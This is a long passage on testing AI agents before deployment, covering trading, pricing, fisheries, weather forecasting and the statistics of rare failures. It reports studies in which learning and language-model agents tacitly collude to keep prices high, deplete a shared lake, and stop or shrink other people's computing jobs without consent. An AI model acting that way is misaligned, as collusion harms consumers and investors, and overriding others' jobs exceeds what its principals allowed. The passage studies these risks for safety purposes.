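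High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. But they rarely hold much for long. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* that these traders and other short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts. The high-frequency traders soon began selling to one another, trading 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The extra volume made the company's algorithm sell faster.

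At 2:45:28 the exchange automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Offers to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. During the pause, selling pressure eased and buyers returned. The price soon began to recover.

Trading in individual shares was still disrupted. Many firms that normally offer to buy and sell shares used programs that paused trading after sudden price moves so that staff could check for bad data. Each pause was sensible, but together they left some shares with almost no buyers. Orders to sell at any price were then filled at placeholder bids of a penny, while some orders to buy were filled at $100,000 a share. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their level a few minutes earlier. The exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. The SEC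 and exchanges also introduced five-minute halts for large S&P 500 shares whose price moved 10% within five minutes.

Some of the missing controls belonged inside one firm and others in the market. A price limit could have slowed the original sale. Halts for individual shares, coordinated across exchanges, could have given buyers time to return. An agent that stops and calls a person when data looks strange may be safe in a hospital, but thousands of trading agents that do so at the same time could leave a falling market without enough buyers.

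Explanations of the crash still differ. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing fake orders that they said had contributed to it. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the usual relationship between high-frequency traders' holdings and price changes stayed the same when prices fell. A sudden malfunction in their trading programs is therefore an unlikely cause, and a test looking only for unusual behaviour would probably have missed the danger.

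### Algorithms that learn not to compete

Two rival firms both earn more if they keep prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the other. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple learning programs would keep prices high in a simulated market instead of undercutting each other. If a product costs $1 to make, competing firms in this market would charge about $1.47 and a cartel about $1.92. For every 100 potential customers, each firm would make about $22 by competing and $34 in the cartel. A firm that undercut its cartel partner would make about $41 once, so undercutting pays only if the partner does not retaliate.

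Each program used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. It had 15 possible prices and kept a score for each one, given the two prices charged in the previous period. That made 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 scores. After each period it updated one of them:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best next score)

Here α sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and δ sets how much future profit counts. At first the programs chose prices at random, and they gradually relied more on their scores. Nobody told them to cooperate, and they could not communicate.

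Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions at each setting. On average, profits ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. If one program cut its price, the other responded with cuts of its own, and both later returned to high prices. When the researchers lowered the discount factor δ from 0.95 to 0.35, which made future retaliation matter much less, the extra profit fell from over 80% to 16% of the gap between competitive and cartel profits. This is good evidence that the programs had learned to collude instead of merely failing to find the best price. Substantial collusion remained with three or four firms.

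In a typical setting, the programs took about 850,000 periods to settle, which is more than 2,300 years for a shop that changes its prices daily and about 590 days for a website that changes them every minute. *Artificial Collusion* objects that Q-learning reaches collusion too slowly to matter to a firm, and that the experiments commit competitors to the same algorithm. Calvano and colleagues accept that speed is an open question, though their programs began raising prices long before they settled.

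Newer algorithms weaken the objection that collusion takes too long to learn. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested one that could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, or about 35 days if it sets one price a minute. But retaliation made a one-period price cut unprofitable in only 36% of simulations, so fast collusion was far from certain.

### Language models that set prices

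A language model needs no such training period, because it can start pricing from a written instruction. Fish and colleagues used the same kind of market but had a separate GPT-4 agent make each firm's decisions. Every period, the agent received its costs, the recent prices, its own sales and notes it had written earlier. Its main instruction was to maximise long-run profit. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

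The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of 300 periods for each. One told the agent not to take actions that would undermine profitability. The other mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more of the product. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were higher under the first, with total profits close to those of a monopoly. Prices sometimes rose above the level that would have maximized a monopoly's profits.

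Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in their pricing simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so the notes influenced its decision, regardless of what the model understood. The main results also held with GPT-5.2 and when competing firms used different kinds of pricing agent.

A company could raise prices this way without intending to, and its lawyers might find nothing wrong with the agent's instructions. To detect the problem, a tester would have to run the agent against competitors and compare the resulting prices with an estimate of the competitive price. That is easy in a simulator with known costs and demand but much harder in a real market.

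Agents may also avoid competing by specialising. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models decided how much of several goods to produce and ended up dividing the market between them.

### Collusion in trading

If several funds privately know that a share is worth more than its price, each is tempted to buy a lot before the others do. Heavy buying quickly moves the price to the true value, which ends the opportunity. The funds can earn more in total if they all buy cautiously.

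Dou and colleagues simulated informed traders as Q-learning programs. The programs traded repeatedly with a market maker, who set the price, and with other investors who lacked the information. Without agreeing or communicating, the programs learned to trade cautiously and earned more than they would have by competing. As a result, prices reflected the true value of assets less accurately and other investors found it harder to trade.

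In calm markets, trading programs could detect aggressive trading from a large price move. They responded by trading aggressively themselves, which reduced everyone's profits and made it worthwhile to trade cautiously.

In noisy markets, the cause was a flaw in learning. For example, an aggressive strategy might lose $22 or gain $38 with equal chance, averaging an $8 gain, while a cautious one reliably gains $6. If a program tries the aggressive strategy once and loses $22, it may never try it again, and so never learn that it earns more on average. If the program gains $38, it keeps using the strategy until bad luck lowers the strategy's score. Aggressive strategies therefore tend to disappear. If every program has the same flaw, they all trade cautiously and earn more.

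Market makers may learn something similar. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) cites a study by Cont and Xiong in which competing market makers, also trained by reinforcement learning, kept the gap between their buying and selling prices above the competitive level.

### Whether real algorithms collude

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling this collusion, because the word means a secret agreement and Dou and colleagues found none. Whether there was an agreement matters for deciding who broke the law, but investors could lose the same amount either way. Dou and colleagues note that antitrust enforcers currently look for communication or shared intent, so enforcers could miss harm that involves neither.

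A more serious concern is that the laboratory conditions may not exist in real markets. Dou and colleagues gave every program the same algorithm and settings. They argue that identical algorithms help but are not necessary, and that real traders might converge on similar ones by using the same underlying models. They also think traders would avoid upgrading to a better algorithm, since rivals would upgrade too and everyone's profits would shrink. This is their least convincing claim, because trading firms already spend heavily to get ahead of one another.

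Some evidence comes from ordinary commerce. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied German petrol stations and found that where two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted pricing algorithms. They had to infer from price patterns which stations had adopted the algorithms. Fish and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Adams and colleagues in which companies that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than others. Neither finding proves that algorithms learned to retaliate, since software can also raise profits by estimating demand better.

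The evidence for securities markets is more limited. Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, said that machines in high-frequency trading already showed cooperative behaviour without human input, but a regulator's remark is much weaker evidence than a study of actual trades. The experiments strongly support the claim that learning algorithms can collude but give little indication of how often they do.

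### Herding and shared mistakes

Traders herd when they ignore their own information and copy others, which can inflate bubbles and deepen crashes. In the 2025 Federal Reserve study *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee used language models instead of people to repeat classic laboratory experiments on herding. Each participant receives a private clue about an asset's value and sees how earlier participants traded. The models relied mostly on their own clues and made more rational decisions than people had. Hansen and Lee conclude that AI trading advice could lead to fewer bubbles.

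The models did herd when researchers explicitly guided them to maximise profit in situations where following others was the best choice. They also showed some human biases. A bank could therefore change a model's behaviour by changing its instructions, as Fish and colleagues found with prices.

Traders can also make the same trade without copying each other. If 100 funds ask the same model to interpret a central bank's statement and it misreads one word, all 100 may sell without seeing what the others did. The Federal Reserve study does not measure this risk. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that the risk matters because markets with naive traders can produce good prices only if the traders' errors are independent. In the prediction market described earlier, the errors of agents that shared a model were far from independent.

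Funds that use the same model may still give it different data, instructions and deadlines. A pension fund that sells over a month doesn't have to react like a trader who closes every position by evening. Human analysts also read the same reports and learn the same theories.

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that wider use of AI could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress. It also considered the possibility that a model might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from major economies, listed correlated trading and dependence on a few AI suppliers as vulnerabilities. In October 2025 it found that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI adoption and lacked good data.

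### What firms have to test

The EU's rules for algorithmic trading, which have applied since 2018, come closest to requiring a pre-deployment study. A firm must test an algorithm in an environment separate from live trading before first using it and before any substantial update. It must then limit the algorithm's initial live use, for example by capping the size of its orders and the number of exchanges where it trades. The firm must also be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once.

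These rules require firms to check that an algorithm will not contribute to disorderly markets, but a firm can test this only against past data or simulated traders. A required stress test runs the system at twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. This can show whether the computers can handle that volume, but not whether the firm's selling would cause its rivals to sell. The definition of an update could also be a problem, because a small change to an agent's instructions may change how it behaves.

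The US market access rule focuses on the last point before an order reaches an exchange. A broker must have controls that block orders that exceed its credit or capital limits or look mistaken or duplicated. It must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them each year. The rule already applied when Knight failed, and Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the company complied. SEC investigators found that the staff's assessment mainly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It did not cover what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned.

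In the UK, firms can volunteer for AI Live Testing, in which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) helps them decide how to assess and monitor an AI system that they are ready to try in real conditions. The first group, announced in December 2025, included Monzo, NatWest and Santander. Participating firms must still follow existing rules. The trials could show how customers respond to an agent, which no simulator can reliably predict. However, they assess individual firms' systems, so they cannot show how large numbers of trading agents would react to one another.

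The formula for spreading errors shows how much such tests can miss. Suppose ten firms each have an agent that sells when prices fall, and each agent alone has a *k* of 0.08. In a test of one agent, an initial fall of 2% grows to about 2.2%, so every agent passes. When all ten run together, *k* is 0.8 and the same fall grows to 10%. If five of the agents instead bought the same amount when prices fell, the agents' effects would cancel out. A firm that tested only its own agent could not tell which of these markets it was about to enter.

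Exchanges and regulators are better placed to test how different firms' AI agents behave when they trade in the same market. EU exchanges already have to offer members a simulation of their trading system that includes disorderly conditions, and they could in principle invite several firms to connect their agents at once. Firms would need assurance that competitors could not learn their strategies, and they would have to submit the agents they actually use. In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the Bank of England and the FCA to run stress tests designed for AI. Such a test would need to include enough of the market's large traders, since the agents left out could be the ones that turn a small fall into a large one.

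## Environmental management

A faulty fishing quota may look fine for years, because surveys of fish are imprecise and the stock shrinks slowly at first, whereas a faulty trading program can ruin a firm within an hour. AI already supplies weather forecasts to people who manage rivers and farmland, but agents that would make the management decisions themselves are still mostly proposals. Fisheries scientists have spent almost 40 years testing automatic decision rules in simulation before managers adopt them, and their record is a useful guide to what pre-deployment study can and can't do.

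### What agents would decide

An agent running a reservoir would choose how much water to release before a storm. Releasing too little risks a flood, and releasing too much wastes water that farms and households may need in a dry summer. The table lists this decision and four others, each with a measure that an agent could easily track.

| Decision | What the agent would choose | Convenient measure | What the measure can miss |
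|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir release | How much water to let out, and when | Water level | Harm to river life downstream |
| Irrigation | Which fields get water | Crop yield | Falling groundwater |
| Fishing quota | Next season's catch | Catch per day of fishing | Boats getting better at finding the last fish |
| Fire response | Where to send crews, what to let burn | Area burned | Dead wood building up for a larger fire |
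| Pest removal | Which animals to kill | Number killed | The cause of the outbreak |

Conventional controllers already open valves and dam gates by fixed rules, and the power and water utilities described earlier face some of the same choices as environmental managers. Utilities can measure voltage or pressure within seconds, but a river or forest may take years to respond to a decision. By then the weather has also changed, so it is hard to tell what effect the decision had.

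### Robots on the Great Barrier Reef

Pest removal is an early example of a machine acting alone. Crown-of-thorns starfish eat coral, and there are too few divers to kill them everywhere they gather. *COTSbot eliminating invasive reef species*, a Queensland University of Technology project page, describes an underwater robot that finds the starfish with a camera and injects them with poison. The university designed it to search for up to eight hours and give more than 200 injections, with divers following a few days later to kill the remaining starfish.

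Researchers gave a robot that injects crown-of-thorns starfish more autonomy in stages. According to Cosmos' *Robot delivers lethal injection to crown of thorns starfish*, they first tethered the robot to a boat, checked every starfish it identified and approved each injection. Once it worked well under supervision, they let it act alone while they watched. In August 2018, QUT announced that a low-cost robot, RangerBot, was ready for testing on the Great Barrier Reef (*Robot reef protector sees a new way to check Great Barrier Reef*, 2018).

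Approval was practical partly because a person can recognise a starfish in a picture within seconds, whereas nobody can check a fishing quota that way. It was also practical because a wrong injection kills only one animal. If one injection in 100 hit something else, a full trip would kill about two other creatures.

A robot that kills every starfish it targets might still not save the reef. The starfish are native to it, and Scientific American reported that their numbers may have grown rapidly because people overfished their predators. If so, a robot could kill thousands without ending the outbreak. To find out whether the robots help, researchers would have to compare coral on treated and untreated reefs over several years.

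### How a fishery can fail unnoticed

A standard model of a fish stock shows how a small error can do great damage before anyone notices. If *N* is the stock in tonnes, each year it grows by

*rN*(1 − *N*/*K*)

where *K* is the largest stock the water can support and *r* is the growth rate when fish are few. A small stock has few parents and a large one runs short of food, so growth is fastest at *K*/2, where it equals *rK*/4. That is the largest catch the stock can sustain.

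Suppose *K* is 1,000 tonnes and *r* is 0.4, so the largest sustainable catch is 100 tonnes a year. An agent that estimates *r* at 0.5 will calculate 125 tonnes. If the stock starts at 500 tonnes and boats catch 125 tonnes a year at a steady rate, the stock after *t* years is 500 − 250 tan(*t*/10) tonnes, with the angle in radians.

| Years of fishing | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
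| Tonnes of fish left | 500 | 475 | 423 | 363 | 289 | 185 | 9 |

The last fish disappear a few weeks into the twelfth year. In the first year the stock falls by only 25 tonnes, to 475, and a survey that is typically wrong by 20% could easily give an estimate anywhere from 380 to 570 tonnes. Even after five years, when more than a quarter of the fish are gone, such a survey could plausibly give an estimate of 435 tonnes.

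An agent that learned the true value of *r* at that point and cut the catch to the "sustainable" 100 tonnes a year would still wipe out the stock, because the remaining 363 tonnes grow by only about 92 tonnes a year. The agent would have to cut the catch below 92 tonnes, or below about 60 if it made the cut after nine years.

The model also lets a depleted stock recover more easily than a real one might. If all fishing stopped when nine tonnes were left, the modelled stock would return to 500 tonnes in about 12 years. But real fish may become too scattered to breed, or another species may take over their food, and then closing the fishery no longer brings them back.

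The same mistake about *r* does much less harm under a different rule. The agent could take fish at a rate of 25% of the current stock per year instead of a fixed 125 tonnes. The two rules give the same catch when the stock is 500 tonnes, but under the percentage rule the catch shrinks with the stock, which settles at 375 tonnes with a catch of about 94 tonnes a year. The error then reduces the catch to 6% below the best possible level instead of destroying the fishery. This protection depends on accurate surveys. If they consistently overestimated the stock by 60%, the agent would be taking 40% of the actual stock a year, which is as fast as the fish can multiply, and the stock would decline towards zero.

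### Testing harvest rules in simulation

Fisheries scientists compare such rules before using them, through a method called management strategy evaluation. Punt, Butterworth and colleagues (2014), in *Management strategy evaluation*, set out how to do it:

1. Managers choose objectives, such as a high average catch and a low risk of depletion, and attach a number to each.
2. Scientists list what they do not know about the fish, the environment and the fishing.
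3. They build several computer models of the fishery that cover this uncertainty, and fit them to real data where possible.
4. They run each candidate rule in every model. The rule receives only simulated survey data, with realistic errors, and the catch it sets changes the simulated stock.
5. Managers compare the results and choose a rule.

A very small version of this needs only the growth formula. The table shows results for four rules in three possible worlds, where each fishery starts at 500 tonnes and surveys are perfect.

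| Rule | True *r* = 0.3 | True *r* = 0.4 | True *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch 125 tonnes a year | Gone in 7 years | Gone in 11 years | Stock 500, catch 125 |
| Catch 100 tonnes a year | Gone in 12 years | Stock 500, catch 100 | Stock 724, catch 100 |
| Catch 25% of the stock a year | Stock 167, catch 42 | Stock 375, catch 94 | Stock 500, catch 125 |
| Catch 15% of the stock a year | Stock 500, catch 75 | Stock 625, catch 94 | Stock 700, catch 105 |

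An agent confident that *r* is 0.5 would have no reason to choose the 15% rule, which gives up 20 tonnes a year in that world. A manager who is unsure might well prefer it because it performs tolerably in all three worlds. The method mainly helps by shifting the question from which estimate is best to which rule still works if the estimate is wrong.

The International Whaling Commission has used the method since the late 1980s. Its simulations typically cover 100 years, and some bowhead whales live longer. The commission uses such tests to set limits on bowhead hunting by aboriginal peoples in Alaska and Russia. The limits count whales struck rather than landed, because hunters lose some of the whales they wound.

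The International Whaling Commission (IWC) paused commercial whaling in the 1980s, partly because scientists could not calculate safe catch limits from uncertain data. According to Hammond and Donovan, the commission adopted a procedure in 1994 after eight years of work and thorough testing in simulations, but had not yet implemented it when they wrote. The IWC's *Resolution 1994-5* (1994) still called for a thorough investigation of past catch records. Governments also disagree about whether anyone should hunt whales for profit, and simulations cannot settle that disagreement.

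A tested rule can also go out of date. From 1998 to 2012, managers of the Pacific sardine fishery used a rule that relied on an estimated link between environmental conditions and the survival of young fish. New information changed the estimate, and scientists had to run the evaluation again.

Rochet and Rice (2009) doubted the method itself, asking in the subtitle of *Simulation-based management strategy evaluation* whether it was "ignorance disguised as mathematics". In *Purported flaws in management strategy evaluation*, Butterworth, Bentley and colleagues (2010) agreed that scientists must represent uncertainty carefully and document their work, but thought other criticisms rested on misunderstandings. Punt and colleagues accept that a poor evaluation can be worse than traditional advice based on one best assessment. They recommend letting people override the rule in rare "exceptional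 circumstances".

Testing an AI agent this way would be harder than testing a formula, which always gives the same answer for the same data and takes almost no time to run. Trying an agent in 1,000 simulated fisheries for 50 years each would require 50,000 decisions. At five minutes per decision, that would take about 174 days, or less than two days with 100 copies running at once, and a new version of the model could require repeating the tests. It would be faster to have the agent propose harvest rules, then test the best one and lock it in place so that the agent can't change next year's quota by itself.

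### New Zealand's lobsters

New Zealand's rock lobster fisheries provide a longer record of tested rules in use. The country's first such rule, in 1997, aimed to rebuild stocks in two southern areas. By 2015 the stock in one of them, Otago, was twice the agreed reference level, according to the National Rock Lobster Management Group's *Review of Rock Lobster Sustainability Measures for 1 April 2018* (2018). Changing currents and temperatures also affect lobster numbers, so the rule may not fully explain this result.

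Agreeing on a rule beforehand also made cuts easier to accept. The industry did not oppose two early cuts, but a cut in another area at about the same time led to litigation. Webber and Starr (2020) report in *Operational management procedures for NZ rock lobster* that tested rules were in place in six of the nine lobster areas in 2019.

The Hauraki Gulf and Bay of Plenty was one area that still had no rule by then. Scientists estimated that its spawning stock of lobsters in 2016 was 18.5% of the unfished level, and government policy calls for a formal rebuilding plan below 20%. Everyone in the management group accepted a total catch of about 190 tonnes, down from 416.5, but they disagreed about how to divide the cut. Commercial and Māori customary members wanted 100 tonnes for commercial boats and 34 for recreational fishers, while recreational members wanted 80 and 50. The law left the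 choice to a minister. An agent told to protect the lobsters would have had almost no basis for choosing, because the combined commercial and recreational catch differed by only four tonnes between the two proposals.

The rules depended on catch rates, which can mislead. If boats get 3% better at finding lobsters each year, the catch rate can stay level while the stock falls by a quarter over ten years. In 2019 the government replaced paper catch records with electronic ones. Fishers used three software platforms that implemented the requirements differently, so scientists could no longer compare new catch rates with old ones. *Review of Red Rock Lobster Stock Assessment Modelling* (de Lestang, Haddon and Hoyle, 2024) lists repairing this data as its top recommendation. An agent that treated the new figures as a continuation of the old series could have changed quotas in response to differences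 caused by the software.

For several years, no area used the tested rules. Otago's rule returned in 2023 without a new simulation test, and the neighbouring Southern area got a new rule that scientists had tested, according to *Operational management procedures for New Zealand rock lobster in CRA7 and CRA8* (2025). In 2024 an independent panel, de Lestang and colleagues, still judged the use of such rules "inherently risky". The panel advised the government either to show that the rules did not add risk or to use them only to hold catches steady or reduce them.

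A sensible limit would let an agent lower a fishing quota on its own but require a person to approve any increase. Boat owners would lose income from unnecessary cuts, as solar owners did from false rejections in Xia's simulated grid. A reservoir offers no equally safe option, because holding water and releasing it can both do serious harm.

### Language models sharing a resource

Several agents fishing from one lake can empty it even if each takes an amount that looks reasonable. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) tested this with a simulation called GovSim. Five language-model agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's capacity, but if less than five tonnes are left, the stock collapses permanently.

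Each agent can safely take 10 tonnes a month. If each takes 12, the lake's fish stock falls to 40 tonnes and recovers only to 80. The next month it falls to 20 and recovers to 40, and in the third month there are too few fish for each agent to take 12.

Piatti and colleagues ran 15 models through this scenario and two like it, one about sheep on a pasture and one about factories polluting a river. The best, GPT-4o, preserved the resource for the full 12 months in 53% of runs, and most models never did. When a selfish newcomer joined a group of GPT-4o agents, survival fell to 33%. Agents did better when they could talk to one another and when researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

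Those models are long out of date, and newer work gives mixed results. *Theory of Scene* (2026), which tests a method for reasoning about shared situations, gives an example in which all five agents in the GovSim lake took exactly ten tonnes without any of them proposing that amount. But in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents could write and vote on binding rules for the lake, and they voted down their own rules that would have saved the group. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites other experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation. A manager therefore can't assume that a model able to calculate the safe catch will keep to it in a group.

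AI agents can also underuse a shared resource. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gave agents a choice between two services, one of which had recovered from a failure. In one test, nine identical agents could have completed eight jobs by dividing themselves between the services. If they all responded to news of the recovery by choosing the recovered service, the other stood idle. Agents that manage fishing fleets and share a model and a data feed could similarly all send their boats to a newly reopened area.

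*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) examined what happens when each person has a separate agent. None of its four settings involves a natural resource, but one resembles farms sharing a river. In that setting, between 4 and 16 researchers each had computing jobs to run overnight, and their shared budget could not cover all the jobs. The table gives the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible result.

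| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent serves everyone | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that can exchange messages | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that cannot | 7% | 2% |

In larger groups, many agents never acted. With four Sonnet 5 agents, 66% of agents acted during the night, compared with 10% when there were 16. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved the Claude teams at every size. When the lead also had instructions to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent.

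This suggests that a river authority should appoint one agent to divide the water before farms bring their own agents. However, the computing budget lasted one night and was not replenished, so the experiment tested sharing but not conservation. A single coordinator's wrong estimate would also affect everyone. If it wrongly estimated the fishery's growth rate, *r*, at 0.5, it could divide 125 tonnes fairly every year and still wipe out the fish.

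### Acting on forecasts of extreme weather

AI agents that manage reservoirs, irrigation and fires would rely on weather forecasts, which increasingly come from AI models that learn from past weather instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere. These models are now more accurate than physics-based ones by most general measures. We don't yet know how well they predict events more extreme than any in their training data, when a mistaken water release or a late evacuation would do the most harm.

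*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three leading AI models with HRES, the detailed physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The comparison covered every heat, cold and wind record over land in 2020. Counting each grid cell and time separately, there were 162,751 heat records alone. HRES had smaller errors at nearly all forecast lengths. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record.

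Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that this comparison is unfair. The AI models each give a single forecast and are trained to predict the average outcome. Suppose there is a 90% chance of 20 millimetres of rain and a 10% chance of 200. A forecast of the average, 38 millimetres, would not warn a reservoir agent of the substantial flood risk. A single run of a physics model produces one possible outcome, so it has a chance of predicting the 200.

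Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles, which are sets of 50 or more forecasts that represent the range of possible weather. For heat records in 2022, every forecast in the physics ensemble was too low in 39–45% of cases, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext2, an AI ensemble. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics ensemble's misses to 9–16%, but the corrected ensemble predicted records too often.

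An agent needs accurate probabilities because it has to weigh one loss against another. If a flood would cost $50 million and releasing water early would cost $2 million, the agent should release the water when the chance of a flood exceeds 4%. Heat records occurred 1.48 times as often as the uncorrected physics ensemble predicted three days ahead, while WeatherNext2's probabilities for them were almost exactly right. If a rainfall forecast understated the flood risk by the same factor as the physics ensemble, a true risk of 5% would appear as 3.4%, and the agent would keep water it should have released.

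These results depend partly on which weather data the forecasts are scored against. Two standard reconstructions of 2022's weather contained about 623,000 and 796,000 heat records, and only 317,000 appeared in both. The AI ensembles clearly beat the physics ensemble on one reconstruction and had mixed results on the other. At weather stations, they did better than the physics ensemble, which missed 62% to 63% of records, but they still missed about half. The study also covers only one year and only temperature, whereas an agent managing a reservoir mainly needs rain forecasts.

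The evidence on rain comes largely from individual storms. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 73 studies in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* and found that physics models generally still predict record-breaking weather better than AI models, although there are few independent tests of AI ensembles. Two AI models predicted Dubai's 2024 downpour up to eight days ahead, even though it was about twice the region's previous maximum in their training data, perhaps because they had learned from similar storms elsewhere. One of them, GraphCast, predicted the location of the record 2021 rain in the Chinese province of Henan better than the physics model HRES, but underestimated the total. An agent using that forecast to lower reservoirs before the storm would have chosen the right ones but not lowered them enough.

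Messori and colleagues found the most consistent gains in systems that combine AI with physics models. Combining them would also protect against mistakes that AI models share. Zhang and colleagues found that the three AI models tended to get the same events wrong, possibly because they had learned from the same historical data. Even if the agent at each dam on a river used a different AI forecast, the agents might all hold back water before the same record storm.

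## How much evidence rare failures require

An agent that controls a dam might face a record storm once in 20 years, so a test lasting a few months would probably miss it. Counting trials without a failure works well for ruling out common failures, but a service that makes millions of decisions a day has to fail so rarely that no affordable test could prove it by counting alone. Testers can reduce the number of trials they need, but each method of doing so relies on an assumption that may be wrong. Driverless taxis have now travelled far enough to reveal failures that years of testing missed.

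### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails on a fraction *p* of its decisions, and that each decision is independent of the others. Its chance of getting through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers usually rule out any failure rate that would give a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out is the one for which

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

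*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If doctors in the Utah pilot reviewed 250 renewals and found no serious mistakes, the statistical rule of three would let them say with 95% confidence only that the rate of such mistakes was below 3/250, or 1.2%. Software that made a serious mistake in an average of one renewal per 100 would still have about a one in 12 chance of making none in 250. The estimate also covers only the mistakes that reviewers recognise.

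The table shows how many serious failures a hypothetical fleet of agents making 10 million decisions a day could have after a test that found none.

| Clean trials | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures across the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 120,000 a day |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 a day |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 30 a day |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 11 a year |
| 11 billion | 2.7 in 10 billion | 1 a year |

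These are upper limits, and the true figures could be far lower. But a utility or hospital that requires fewer than one serious failure a year would need about 11 billion clean trials, or three years of the whole fleet's work. At one cent each, the trials would cost $110 million, assuming that simulated trials count as evidence at all.

A single failure raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the test would need 17 billion trials instead of 11 billion. Fixing the fault doesn't remove the need for more trials, because the repaired agent is a new version and the repair may have introduced another fault. The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use, and that testers chose *n* in advance instead of stopping when the results looked good.

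### Aircraft and cars

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that this requirement is not excessive, since at that failure rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

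They calculated what an observer with no prior opinion of a program should conclude after watching it run without failure. The chance that it will run for another *t* hours after *t*₀ clean ones is

*t*₀ / (*t* + *t*₀)

After a program runs for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will last another 1,000. For an even chance of another billion hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours without failing, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine.

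Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns too. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from tests of a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the average time between failures rose only 3.6 times. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, leaving those that take longest to find.

In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of RAND, a US research organisation, applied similar reasoning to driverless cars. They started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

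If the cars do have fatal crashes, the test takes much longer. Suppose they are truly 20% safer than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing this would take about 5 billion miles, or 225 years for the same fleet, because the test has to distinguish about 43 deaths from the 54 expected with human drivers. Even a test that long would have only a 50% chance of detecting the improvement. They concluded that developers could not prove such cars safe by test driving alone before selling them, and that regulations should be able to change as evidence accumulates.

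### Why repeated runs count for less

Trials run in software are easy to repeat, so a tester might run each scenario 100 times. The extra runs provide some information because a language model can respond differently each time. But an agent that handles a burst pipe correctly on the first run will probably do so on the second.

Statisticians describe this similarity with a number, ρ. It is 0 if runs of one scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if every run of a scenario gives the same result. When each scenario has *m* runs, the total number of runs has to be divided by the design effect:

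1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With 10,000 scenarios, 100 runs of each and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 50.5. The million runs are worth only about 19,800 independent ones. If all of them are clean, the tester can rule out failure rates above about one in 6,600, and not above one in 333,000 as the raw total would suggest. More repeats would hardly help, because even an infinite number would be worth only 20,000 independent runs. Writing more scenarios helps much more:

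| Scenarios | Runs of each | Equivalent independent runs (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 19,800 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 182,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

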